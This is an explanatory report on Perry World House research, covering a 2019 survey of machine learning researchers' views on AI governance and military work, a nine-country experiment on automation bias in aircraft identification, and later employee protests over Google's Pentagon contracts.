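# Perry World House research on machine learning researchers' views and on automation bias

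## The research programme and the ideas it tests

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs. Scholars there have pursued two lines of research on artificial intelligence (AI), with particular attention to military uses. In one, they asked the researchers who build AI what they thought of its governance and of weapons research. In the other, they gave people a simulated military task and advice from an algorithm, then recorded whether they took the advice. Two political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, worked on both.

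The second line of research addresses a practical worry about the decision-support systems that armed forces are adopting. This software analyses data and recommends a choice, which a person can accept or reject. The person is supposed to be the safeguard, but is a poor one if they approve whatever the software recommends. A US-led declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that there are still few experiments on how soldiers use such systems.

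### The people and their institutions

A gift from the Penn trustee Richard C. Perry and his wife Lisa established the centre, according to Penn Today's *Penn Hosts Ribbon Cutting for New Global Center, Perry World House*. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House set to commemorate 10th anniversary this fall* (2026) dates its founding to September 2016. Horowitz's University of Pennsylvania CV lists him as associate director from 2015, interim director from 2019 and director from 2020. In April 2022 he left for the Pentagon, where he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and ran a new office for policy on emerging technologies, including AI. He left the Pentagon in August 2024 and again directs Perry World House.

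Kahn started as a research fellow at Perry World House and helped launch its project on emerging technologies. She moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and then to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Lauren Kahn*, she also went on assignment to the Pentagon office that Horowitz headed between 2022 and 2024. She has since returned to CSET. Both authors have therefore worked on defence policy as well as studied it, which is relevant to their argument that militaries can train their people to use AI well.

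For the survey of AI researchers, they worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that developed at Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. Baobao Zhang, the first author, is a political scientist who held postdoctoral posts at MIT and Cornell before joining Syracuse University in autumn 2021. Markus Anderljung is GovAI's director of policy and research. Noemi Dreksler, who trained as an experimental psychologist, led GovAI's survey work before moving to its risk management team. Allan Dafoe founded GovAI and now works on strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. The 2021 paper lists only GovAI as Dafoe's affiliation, but by 2022, when Zhang and colleagues published a short version, Dafoe was also at DeepMind, one of the companies whose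 trustworthiness the survey had asked about. The funders included Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, the Pentagon's social science programme.

### Whom the studies sampled

Zhang and colleagues questioned people who make AI. In *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) questioned officials who might regulate AI or buy it for local government. They then ran their advice experiment on the general public. Three years later, they and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point ran it on cadets who will become army officers.

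| Group | Fieldwork | Respondents | How the authors chose them | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning researchers | September–October 2019 | 524 | Authors of papers at two leading conferences | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 |
| US local officials | October 2020 | 690 | National survey of local officials, weighted to be representative | Horowitz and Kahn, 2021 |
| Adults in nine countries | 2022 | 9,000 | Representative samples in seven countries; urban adults in China and Russia | *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024 |
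| West Point cadets | May 2025 | 236 | Volunteers from a compulsory course in international relations | Kahn and colleagues, 2026 |

The answers in different rows are hard to compare. Researchers and officials gave opinions on different questions, while the public and the cadets did the same task, identifying aircraft.

CivicPulse, which surveys local officials, ran the officials' survey for Horowitz and Kahn. Officials who already used AI at home or at work, or who used services such as Netflix that recommend things by algorithm, tended to be more supportive of other uses of AI. Each extra point on a 0-to-3 scale of self-reported use was associated with 0.235 points more support for autonomous vehicles on a five-point scale, and 0.165 points more for autonomous surgery. Net support (supporters minus opponents) was +45 percentage points for natural disaster planning, +38 for surveillance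 of military targets, −12 for the use of military force and −32 for decisions about prison sentences. For self-driving cars, 39% of officials supported the technology more strongly than they were willing to use it, while 10% were more willing to use it than they were supportive. Horowitz and Kahn call experience with AI the most consistent driver of support, but their regressions on nine further uses of AI don't support this. Experience was a significant predictor for five of them, even at the loose 10% level, while concern about algorithmic bias was significant for all nine. The paper also describes its main scale as running from 1 for strong support to 5 for strong opposition, but treats the higher average for vehicles (3.14, against 2.96 for surgery) as the more favourable, so the printed labels are presumably reversed.

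### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In the Texas National Security Review podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz gave the example of an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that people treat as if it were right 90% or 95% of the time. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is reliable.

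People can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion when they use a spellchecker. Suppose it flags 100 words in a long document and proposes a replacement for each, and 80 of the replacements are right. A writer who meant "definitely" but accepts "defiantly" makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice from an automated system. A few lines down, the same writer has typed "form" for "from". The spellchecker doesn't flag it because "form" is a real word, and the writer leaves the mistake in, having come to treat the absence of red lines as proof of good spelling. This is an error of omission, a failure to act because the system gave no alert. A writer shows algorithm aversion by insisting on "accomodate" despite knowing that the program is usually right about double letters.

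Calibrated reliance means following a system's advice about as often as its accuracy justifies. For example, a writer whose spellchecker is weak on surnames accepts its ordinary corrections quickly but looks up the surnames.

A single error of commission doesn't prove bias. If the writer spells worse than the program and has no dictionary, accepting all 100 replacements is sensible, even though 20 of them will be wrong. We can call reliance excessive only if we know what the person could have done without the machine. Kahn and colleagues therefore count only the easier trials, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Their design captures errors of commission but not of omission.

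A person can have little of either bias, seldom following bad advice and also seldom rejecting good advice. The spellchecker example illustrates this with five writers who face the same 100 suggestions. The results for the two writers who decide at random are averages.

| Writer's policy | Wrong replacements accepted (of 20) | Right replacements rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
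| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Accept 80, chosen at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Check each one in a dictionary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of figures gives the rate of mistakes when the advice is wrong, and the second gives the rate when it is right. The two rates come from different occasions, so they need not add up to a fixed total. A writer who simply becomes more suspicious of the program will make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second, but one who gets better at telling good suggestions from bad ones can make fewer of both. A writer might also learn to spot bad suggestions while still rejecting good ones as often as before, which is roughly what Kahn and colleagues found when they compared cadets with the public.

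They say that heavy automation bias necessarily means little algorithm aversion, but that an absence of automation bias need not produce aversion. The second claim is right. The first is true of a person who accepts nearly all advice, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a person who decides by coin toss accepts half of the bad advice and rejects half of the good, and so shows both biases.

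The fourth writer follows advice exactly as often as the program is right, so this writer looks perfectly calibrated in the overall count but still makes more mistakes than the one who accepts everything. Matching the rate helps only if the writer accepts the right suggestions. Researchers therefore have to separate the trials with good advice from the trials with bad advice before they can learn much about calibration.

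Better software does not eliminate automation bias and may make it worse. Nobody relies on an algorithm that is no more accurate than a coin toss, as Horowitz pointed out in the *Texas National Security Review* interview, but users of one that is right nine times in ten get little practice in doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in support. In the studies it covered, people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

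### What each kind of evidence can establish

An opinion survey with a good sample shows what share of a group holds a view at the time of asking. It can also show which views and habits go together, but not why. For example, local officials who use AI are more enthusiastic about it, but they may use it because they were already enthusiastic. A survey also doesn't record what people do, so a researcher who says they would resign over weapons work might not resign when their salary is at stake.

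Opinions also change, sometimes quickly. Dreksler and Zhang later worked on a repeated survey of local US officials, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The team asked the same questions of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. (The researcher survey also had 524 respondents, by coincidence.) Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two waves is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out other influences. The 2019 survey of researchers and the 2020 survey of officials were each run only once, before ChatGPT's release.

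A survey experiment is a questionnaire in which respondents randomly receive different versions. In the aircraft task, the versions varied randomly in whether the advice came from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and in whether it was right. The outcome was the switching rate, the share of trials in which a respondent changed their first answer after receiving advice. The advantage over an opinion survey is that random assignment spreads cautious and confident people evenly across the versions, so any difference in switching rate larger than chance would explain is caused by the version.

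The advantage applies only to what the experimenters randomised. They did not randomise respondents' knowledge of AI or attendance at West Point, so comparisons between more and less knowledgeable respondents, or between cadets and civilians, show only correlations, and the groups may also differ in other ways. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove that training explains the cadets' results. The questionnaire also differed from decisions in a command post, because the typical cadet finished it in 12 minutes, the system was imaginary, and a wrong answer could not kill anyone.

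Case studies of deployed systems examine decisions with real stakes. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own wrong judgment. If that account is right, the case shows that trained people can overrule a correct machine with terrible results, but not how often they do so. Investigators study disasters, and hardly anyone writes up the days when a crew weighed the same system's output sensibly. It is also hard to separate the effect of distrust of the machine from that of stress, because no one can rerun the encounter with a calmer crew.

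Case studies, however, can uncover causes higher in the organization than the individual operator. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure may show no automation bias at all, and the fault lies with whoever wrote it. A questionnaire that respondents fill in alone cannot expose this kind of failure, because they have no commanding officer or standing orders.

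## What machine learning researchers said about AI governance and military work

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, then the two largest general conferences on machine learning. They contacted 3,030 people between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 (17%) replied. Some had papers at the 2018 conferences. Others had published at the 2015 conferences and had already answered a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The team copied that survey's sampling method so that they could compare the two sets of answers.

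Each respondent saw only a random selection of the items, such as five of 13 governance challenges and two of three military applications. This shortened a long questionnaire, but most of the figures are based on answers from far fewer than 524 people. The team preregistered its analysis, recording how it would analyse the answers before doing so. To compare researchers with the public, it used a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. The questionnaire also covered forecasts of AI progress and researchers' immigration decisions, which the team wrote up separately.

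The funders included Open Philanthropy, the Pentagon's Minerva programme, the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The survey found that AI researchers distrust the military, contrary to what a military sponsor might like to hear.

### Trust and priorities

Respondents rated how much they would trust each organisation to act in the public's interest if it were in a position to strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, both averaging above 2. The European Union scored 1.98, the United Nations 1.74 and the US military 0.73. Respondents placed moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but little in Facebook and Chinese technology companies.

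American adults rated the US military at 1.56 and the United Nations at only 1.06. Nationality may explain part of the gap between the public and the researchers on the United Nations, since everyone in the public sample lived in the United States and the researchers worked in several countries. It is a weaker explanation for their gap on the US military, because the survey asked researchers about the military of the country where they did research. As a result, only 56 researchers rated the US military. Their average is imprecise, but the gap of 0.83 is too big to be sampling error. The margin of error would be about 0.34 even if the ratings had been as spread out as the scale allows. Some of the 56 may have been foreigners working at American institutions, but outsiders can't check because Zhang and colleagues withheld the individual answers.

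Researchers and the public agreed more about which problems matter. Both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among their top five. The researchers rated almost every challenge around 2.5 on average, on another 0-to-3 scale where 2 means "somewhat important" and 3 "very important". The exception was reducing risks from US-China competition over AI, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public rated 2.52.

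Zhang and colleagues doubt that this low score of 1.77 shows researchers were relaxed about an AI race. Respondents rated how important it is for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" each challenge. A researcher who thought the rivalry was dangerous, but expected governments to make it worse by trying to manage it, could reasonably have given a low score.

### Safety and publication

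Sixty-eight percent of respondents said AI safety should have a higher priority than it does at present. In the 2016 survey, the figure was 47% according to the 2021 paper, or 49% according to the short version that the same team published a year later.

Concern about AI safety may well have grown between 2016 and 2019, but these two percentages can't show by how much, because the team changed the definition of AI safety after consulting people who work on it. The 2019 version covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Hardly any engineer is against robustness, whatever they think about the more speculative dangers of AI. The same respondents attached less importance than the public to "value alignment", which the survey described as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values.

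The questions on publication came while the field was arguing about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, citing the risk of malicious use. OpenAI first published a paper and a smaller version of the model, and held back the full one for eight months. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of a paper's possible harms. In total, 59% agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have more priority, were more likely to agree.

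Most respondents (84%) also said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Code and training data fell in between, with respondents saying that institutions should encourage researchers to share them but not require it. These answers are compatible with support for review, because a reviewer could approve the release of a method's description but hold back the model. Readers would then know how the method worked, but would have to train their own model to use or misuse it.

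### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Respondents first rated how strongly they would support or oppose researchers in their own country working on a military application, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those who opposed it then said what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on it.

| Application | Average (−2 to 2) | Strongly oppose | Opponents who would do nothing |
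| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The researchers objected mainly to such weapons and much less to military work in general. On average, they slightly favoured work on logistics. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a 2020 CSET survey by Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page, in which US AI professionals were more opposed to battlefield projects than to other defence work. But that survey's example of a battlefield project was an augmented reality headset for soldiers, which is very different from an autonomous weapon.

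The 2019 survey also asked about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Google was a partner until 2018, when it decided not to renew the contract after employees signed an open letter against the work and several resigned. Of the respondents, 59% supported Google's decision. This is more opposition than their answers on surveillance tools would suggest, perhaps because the footage was used for targeting, or because respondents sympathised with colleagues who had objected.

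The most quoted result concerns resignation. Of 306 people who answered the question on lethal autonomous weapons, 226 were opposed, or 74%. Of those opponents, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on such weapons. That is about 95 people, and 95 out of 306 is 31%:

0.74 × 0.42 ≈ 0.31

Dividing the two published percentages, 31% by 42%, gives the share of opponents, about 74%. "31% of researchers" therefore means 31% of the 306 who answered this question. It assumes that everyone who wasn't opposed would stay, which seems safe enough.

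However, the survey offered resigning and threatening to resign as one option, although they are very different acts. Someone who threatens to resign loses little if the employer backs down. Most opponents also chose milder steps, such as avoiding the project (75%), raising the matter with a superior or signing a petition. One in four of those who answered the question, or about a third of the opponents, said they would speak out in the media or online.

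### How far the answers represent the field

Men made up 91% of respondents, an imbalance that Zhang and colleagues say mirrors the field's own. To check for response bias, they compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Respondents were more likely to be academics (80% versus 68%) and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work. The team concede that their method may also miss industry researchers who build products and seldom publish at these conferences, but maintain that their sample is more extensive than those of earlier studies.

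The surplus of academics probably has only a small effect on the results. About 70% of everyone the team contacted worked in academia, so academics are over-represented by about ten percentage points. If opposition to autonomous weapons were 20 points higher among academics than among everyone else, correcting the mix would lower the 74% by only two points. The team found no significant difference between academics and people in industry in their views on sharing research.

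Self-selection is harder to rule out, because researchers who care about the ethics of AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. But the bias would have to be large to overturn the finding that most of those contacted opposed work on these weapons. Even if only 45% of non-respondents were opposed, opponents would still make up half of the 3,030.

The resignation figure is less reliable than the figure for opposition, because academics at universities that have never built weapons were predicting how they would act in a situation they were unlikely to face.

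### Later surveys of researchers

Later surveys of researchers have mostly covered other topics. The largest, by a group at University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers, collected in June and July 2024. The group invited 99,516 people and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. The sample was 81% men, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so it resembles the 2019 sample in these respects.

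The researchers were optimistic, with 87% saying AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and one respondent in that category worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" use AI.

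A person can name misinformation as their greatest worry and still want much more safety research, so comparing the 3% with the 68% who wanted more priority for safety in 2019 does not show that researchers lost interest. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" as a separate category, with another 4%. Other surveys they summarise found support for caution. Of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation.

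*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports AI researchers' views on governing AI systems that might have subjective experiences. About 250 researchers answered each question. On average, they leaned towards developers adopting safeguards now (0.79, where positive scores mean agreement) and against a government ban (−0.91).

The recent surveys on military AI cover groups other than machine learning researchers. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. It is separate from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which also had 9,000 participants in nine countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed national security practitioners for *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, and 96% agreed that humans rather than AI should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. We can't infer from either survey whether the share of AI researchers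 who strongly oppose work on autonomous weapons is higher or lower today than the 58% recorded in 2019.

### The disputes over military contracts

We know more about what some researchers have done. After the Maven dispute, Google published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The following year, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label the company challenged in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted. OpenAI's deal led to staff dissent and at least one senior resignation, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that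 looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

About 600 Google employees signed a letter in April 2026 urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 of them were directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web. The signatories wanted AI to benefit humanity and not to serve "inhumane or extremely harmful" ends, citing lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Google signed the contract anyway. The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan.

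Several people then left Google. A director resigned in June (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), followed by a DeepMind safety researcher who had argued for stronger restrictions (Kanchwala, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had written in April of feeling "incredibly ashamed" to work there (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Kirsch resigned in October. So did the research engineer Sofia Liguori, who objected to Google's contracts with both the Israeli and American militaries. Liguori had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using up sick leave and holiday (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

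This record is not a fair test of the 2019 survey answers. If 42% of the thousand signatories had resigned or threatened to, there would have been about 420 cases, and these reports identify only four people who left. But nobody outside Google knows how many employees privately threatened to resign or left without telling a journalist. The signatories also worked in Google's DeepMind and Cloud divisions, while the survey sampled authors of conference papers, most of them academics.

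The event also differed from the hypothetical one in the 2019 question, in which an organisation had decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model, under a contract which states that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Still, an employee who would resign over a weapons project could read the contract and decide that this wasn't one, or could stay because they had no way to find out how the Pentagon was using the model.

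The protests fit the order in which the 2019 respondents ranked their options, with petitions well ahead of resignation, but they neither confirm nor refute the 31% figure.

They also show how much the risks of protest can change. In 2018 a staff revolt was enough to end Google's part in Maven. A former employee who resigned over that project told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened workers' bargaining position, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. Its competitors have signed similar contracts, so an engineer who leaves on principle has fewer places to go. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of reprisals, in an interview that *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relayed in Chinese. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. If Liguori is right, a count of signatures and resignations will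 understate how many researchers object to the work, though fewer would probably give up a job over it than say they would in a questionnaire about a hypothetical employer.

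## The nine-country experiment on following AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the aircraft task to test whether people's reliance on AI depends on how much they know about it. They conclude that people who know a little about AI rely on it more than people who know either nothing or a great deal.

### The theory

Earlier research had found both automation bias and algorithm aversion, with aversion growing as the stakes rise. Horowitz and Kahn think the two affect people with different levels of AI experience. On their account, someone with almost no exposure to AI is wary of it. Someone who has used a few apps and read a few articles feels they understand it, and defers to it too readily. Someone who has worked with it for years knows where it tends to fail and relies on it selectively.

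They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect. Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who are bad at a task tend to overrate their ability at it, and Carmen Sanchez and Dunning later studied how overconfidence grows in beginners. The parallel is loose because Kruger and Dunning's subjects misjudged themselves, while the idea here is that respondents misjudge AI. A respondent who overrated their own skill at spotting aircraft would ignore the advice. The questionnaire also tested what people knew about AI but didn't ask how well they thought they understood it, so overconfidence is a proposed explanation for the curve that the experiment didn't measure.

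Horowitz and Kahn preregistered four hypotheses. They predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as a person's AI background increases. They also predicted that people would rely on AI more if they trust AI in general, more if the experimenters describe the adviser as well tested, and less if they are confident they can do the task themselves.

### One respondent's session

The questionnaire asks respondents to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by three features, which Kahn and colleagues list as the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Respondents practise on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learn after each one whether they were right.

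She then completes ten test rounds, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. She now has either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft, and the image obscures some of its features. In the harder rounds, the image completely hides one of the three features, so she can't check by eye whether the advice is right.

After a participant answers "friendly" or "enemy", a new screen shows her the opinion of a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The team member is described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The screen also shows her first answer, and she then gives a final one. In about one round in nine, she gets no advice. She reads that her team can't reach her, and her first answer stands.

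In each round, the software randomly chose the adviser, its description, and whether its advice was right. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, and an algorithm described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as still in testing. Participants had little chance of discovering this because the feedback stopped after the practice rounds.

Random advice contradicts a respondent's first answer half the time, however good the respondent is. Someone who always followed the advice would therefore switch answers about 50% of the time. The average switching rate was 23%, so people switched in slightly under half of the cases where the advice contradicted them, assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the advice had confirmed.

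### The countries and the choice of a public sample

The nine countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The first eight ranked in the top 20 of a Stanford University index of national AI strength. Russia ranked lower, but its government has said it wants to lead in AI. Horowitz and Kahn also wanted a mix of regions and of democracies and autocracies.

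They give two reasons for questioning the public instead of soldiers. Most earlier experiments on automation bias had studied aviation, often with pilots, whose training might hide the differences between countries they hoped to compare. They also cite research, including Philip Tetlock's on political forecasting, in which experts made decisions little better than other people's. The second reason is weaker here because people can practise telling one tail shape from another, whereas political forecasting is notoriously hard to get better at.

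### How the index measures AI background

The AI background index runs from 0 to 1 and combines three scores:

background = 0.4 × familiarity + 0.4 × experience + 0.2 × knowledge

Familiarity covers whether people had heard of AI, followed news about it, or studied or worked with it. Experience combines programming, use of everyday applications such as translation sites and voice assistants, and awareness that these applications use AI.

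Knowledge is the score on two quiz questions. It gets half the weight of the others because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both questions correctly. The wording may partly explain this. One question, which Kahn and colleagues reprint, asks what types of AI there are, and the intended answer is presumably "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". Those are ways of training machine learning systems, so an expert who read the question strictly could well have chosen "None of the above".

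Most people scored low on the index. The average was 0.23 and the median about 0.20.

### What people did with the advice

Horowitz and Kahn used a regression to predict how often people at each level of background would switch their answers after AI advice, holding their other characteristics at the average. The predicted rate rises and then falls as background increases, both for the overall index and for each of its parts.

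| Measure | Switching at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

The familiarity curve has the highest peak. It falls after that, but the people most familiar with AI still switched more than those who had barely heard of it. The right-hand end of the knowledge curve represents at most the 25 people with perfect quiz scores, who received AI advice in only about 110 rounds in total.

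The adviser's description had a small effect. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Difficulty had about twice as much effect. In the harder rounds, participants could see less of the aircraft and sensibly switched more often, by 3.5 points for the AI and 4.1 for the human.

Horowitz and Kahn also report that respondents followed well-tested humans most of all, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in testing. They suggest that people expect even a half-trained machine to beat a half-trained human. For the preference to reverse, being described as well tested would have to help the human more than it helps the AI, but the regression estimates of the two effects are practically equal. Their standard errors are about 0.4 points each, so the reversal is a percentage point at most and may be due to chance.

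People who did well in practice relied on the AI less. Those who got none of the five aircraft right switched after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for those who got all five. Good performers also paid more attention to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still in testing. But when the advice came from a well-tested human, people switched around 24% of the time regardless of how they had done in practice.

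The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Respondents rated seven statements about AI, such as whether it is exciting, sinister or more accurate than humans. The description of the algorithm made little difference to people with below-average trust, but those with above-average trust were much more willing to switch if it was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that testing starts to matter once someone is willing to trust the technology at all. But in the regression that produces the background curve, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative (−0.274, significant only at the 10% level). Unless that score is coded in the opposite direction from the trust scale, people who liked AI switched slightly less than others with the same background.

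### Where the curve bends

The regression behind the background curve predicts the log-odds of switching, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching:

log-odds = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

The curve peaks where the two terms balance:

1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42

If people who score zero switch 20% of the time, the constant is about −1.39. A score of 0.86 then gives −1.39 + 1.11 − 1.14 = −1.42, which corresponds to a switching rate of 19%. The same calculation for other scores gives the following predictions.

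| Background score | Who has it | Predicted switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | People with no AI background | 20% |
| 0.20 | The median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | The third quartile | 24% |
| 0.42 | The peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | The highest score in the summary statistics | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

More than three-quarters of respondents scored below the peak, in the range where reliance rises with AI background. The published drop to 16% applies only to a score that no one achieved. The highest scorer in the sample comes out at 19%, barely below someone who knows nothing about AI.

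Most of the curve is also nearly flat. Between scores of 0.20 and 0.63, the prediction stays within about one and a half points. This is relevant to a dispute about whether the 2022 answers are out of date. Many more people have used a chatbot since then, but Kahn and colleagues maintain that the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI and would behave much the same today. If the curve is right, moving the median respondent to the peak would raise switching by little more than a point. Average switching could therefore stay about the same even if Kahn and colleagues are wrong about how much people have learned.

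A squared term forces the curve to be symmetrical around its peak, at least in log-odds. Its coefficient is more than twice its standard error, which is decent evidence that the relationship bends, but a rise that levels off can also produce a significant squared term. A better test of a fall would estimate a separate slope for people above the peak. The raw averages do fall, which supports Horowitz and Kahn's case, but they peak near a score of 0.2 and are already falling past 0.31, where the regression still predicts rising reliance.

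The regression also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, probably because many respondents skipped a question on ideology or answered "don't know" about AI. Those who answered "don't know" are likely to have little background in AI, so the left-hand end of the curve may leave out some of the people with the least background.

### Reliance and bias

Switching counts every change of answer after advice, good or bad. Suppose two respondents each receive advice in 100 rounds, and each is right at first in 50 of them. The advice contradicts each respondent 50 times, 25 times correctly and 25 times wrongly. The first respondent switches only when the advice is right and finishes with 75 correct answers, while the second switches only when it is wrong and finishes with 25. Both have a switching rate of 25%, the peak of the curve, but only the second shows automation bias.

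Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low switching rate among people with no AI background as algorithm aversion, and the similar rate among people with the most background as balanced judgment. Switching rates can't support that distinction, but their appendix has some evidence on whose switches were corrections. It gives the percentage of changes between right and wrong answers that went from wrong to right. Among respondents who had scored below 60% during practice, this percentage rose from about 50% at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest.

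This is better evidence for their theory than the curve. Someone with no skill at the task who switched at random would score about 50%, so the more knowledgeable respondents were telling good advice from bad. But they may simply have looked at the aircraft more carefully. The measure also leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it can't show whether people with more background rejected good advice less often.

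The practice scores also make it hard to call any of this reliance excessive. The average was 2.65 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for guessing, even though participants had unlimited time and nothing was hidden. The scores were spread only slightly more widely than guessing would spread them (a standard deviation of 1.21 against 1.12), so much of the difference between good and bad scores was luck.

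A respondent who is right 53% of the time and reads that an algorithm has been extensively tested could reasonably assume that the algorithm is more accurate and switch to its answer whenever they disagree. Doing so would produce a switching rate of 50%, about double the actual rate. Given what respondents had read about the algorithm, the average respondent may have relied on its advice too little. The advice was not accurate enough for them to gain anything by following it, but hardly any of them could have known that.

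### Trust in an experiment that scores errors separately

An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives clearer evidence on whether people who like AI rely on it too much. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the mistakes. Each participant saw ten tables and judged whether the suggested figure was correct.

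Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a right one. They separately measured the share of wrong figures people accepted and the share of right figures they rejected. Participants with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

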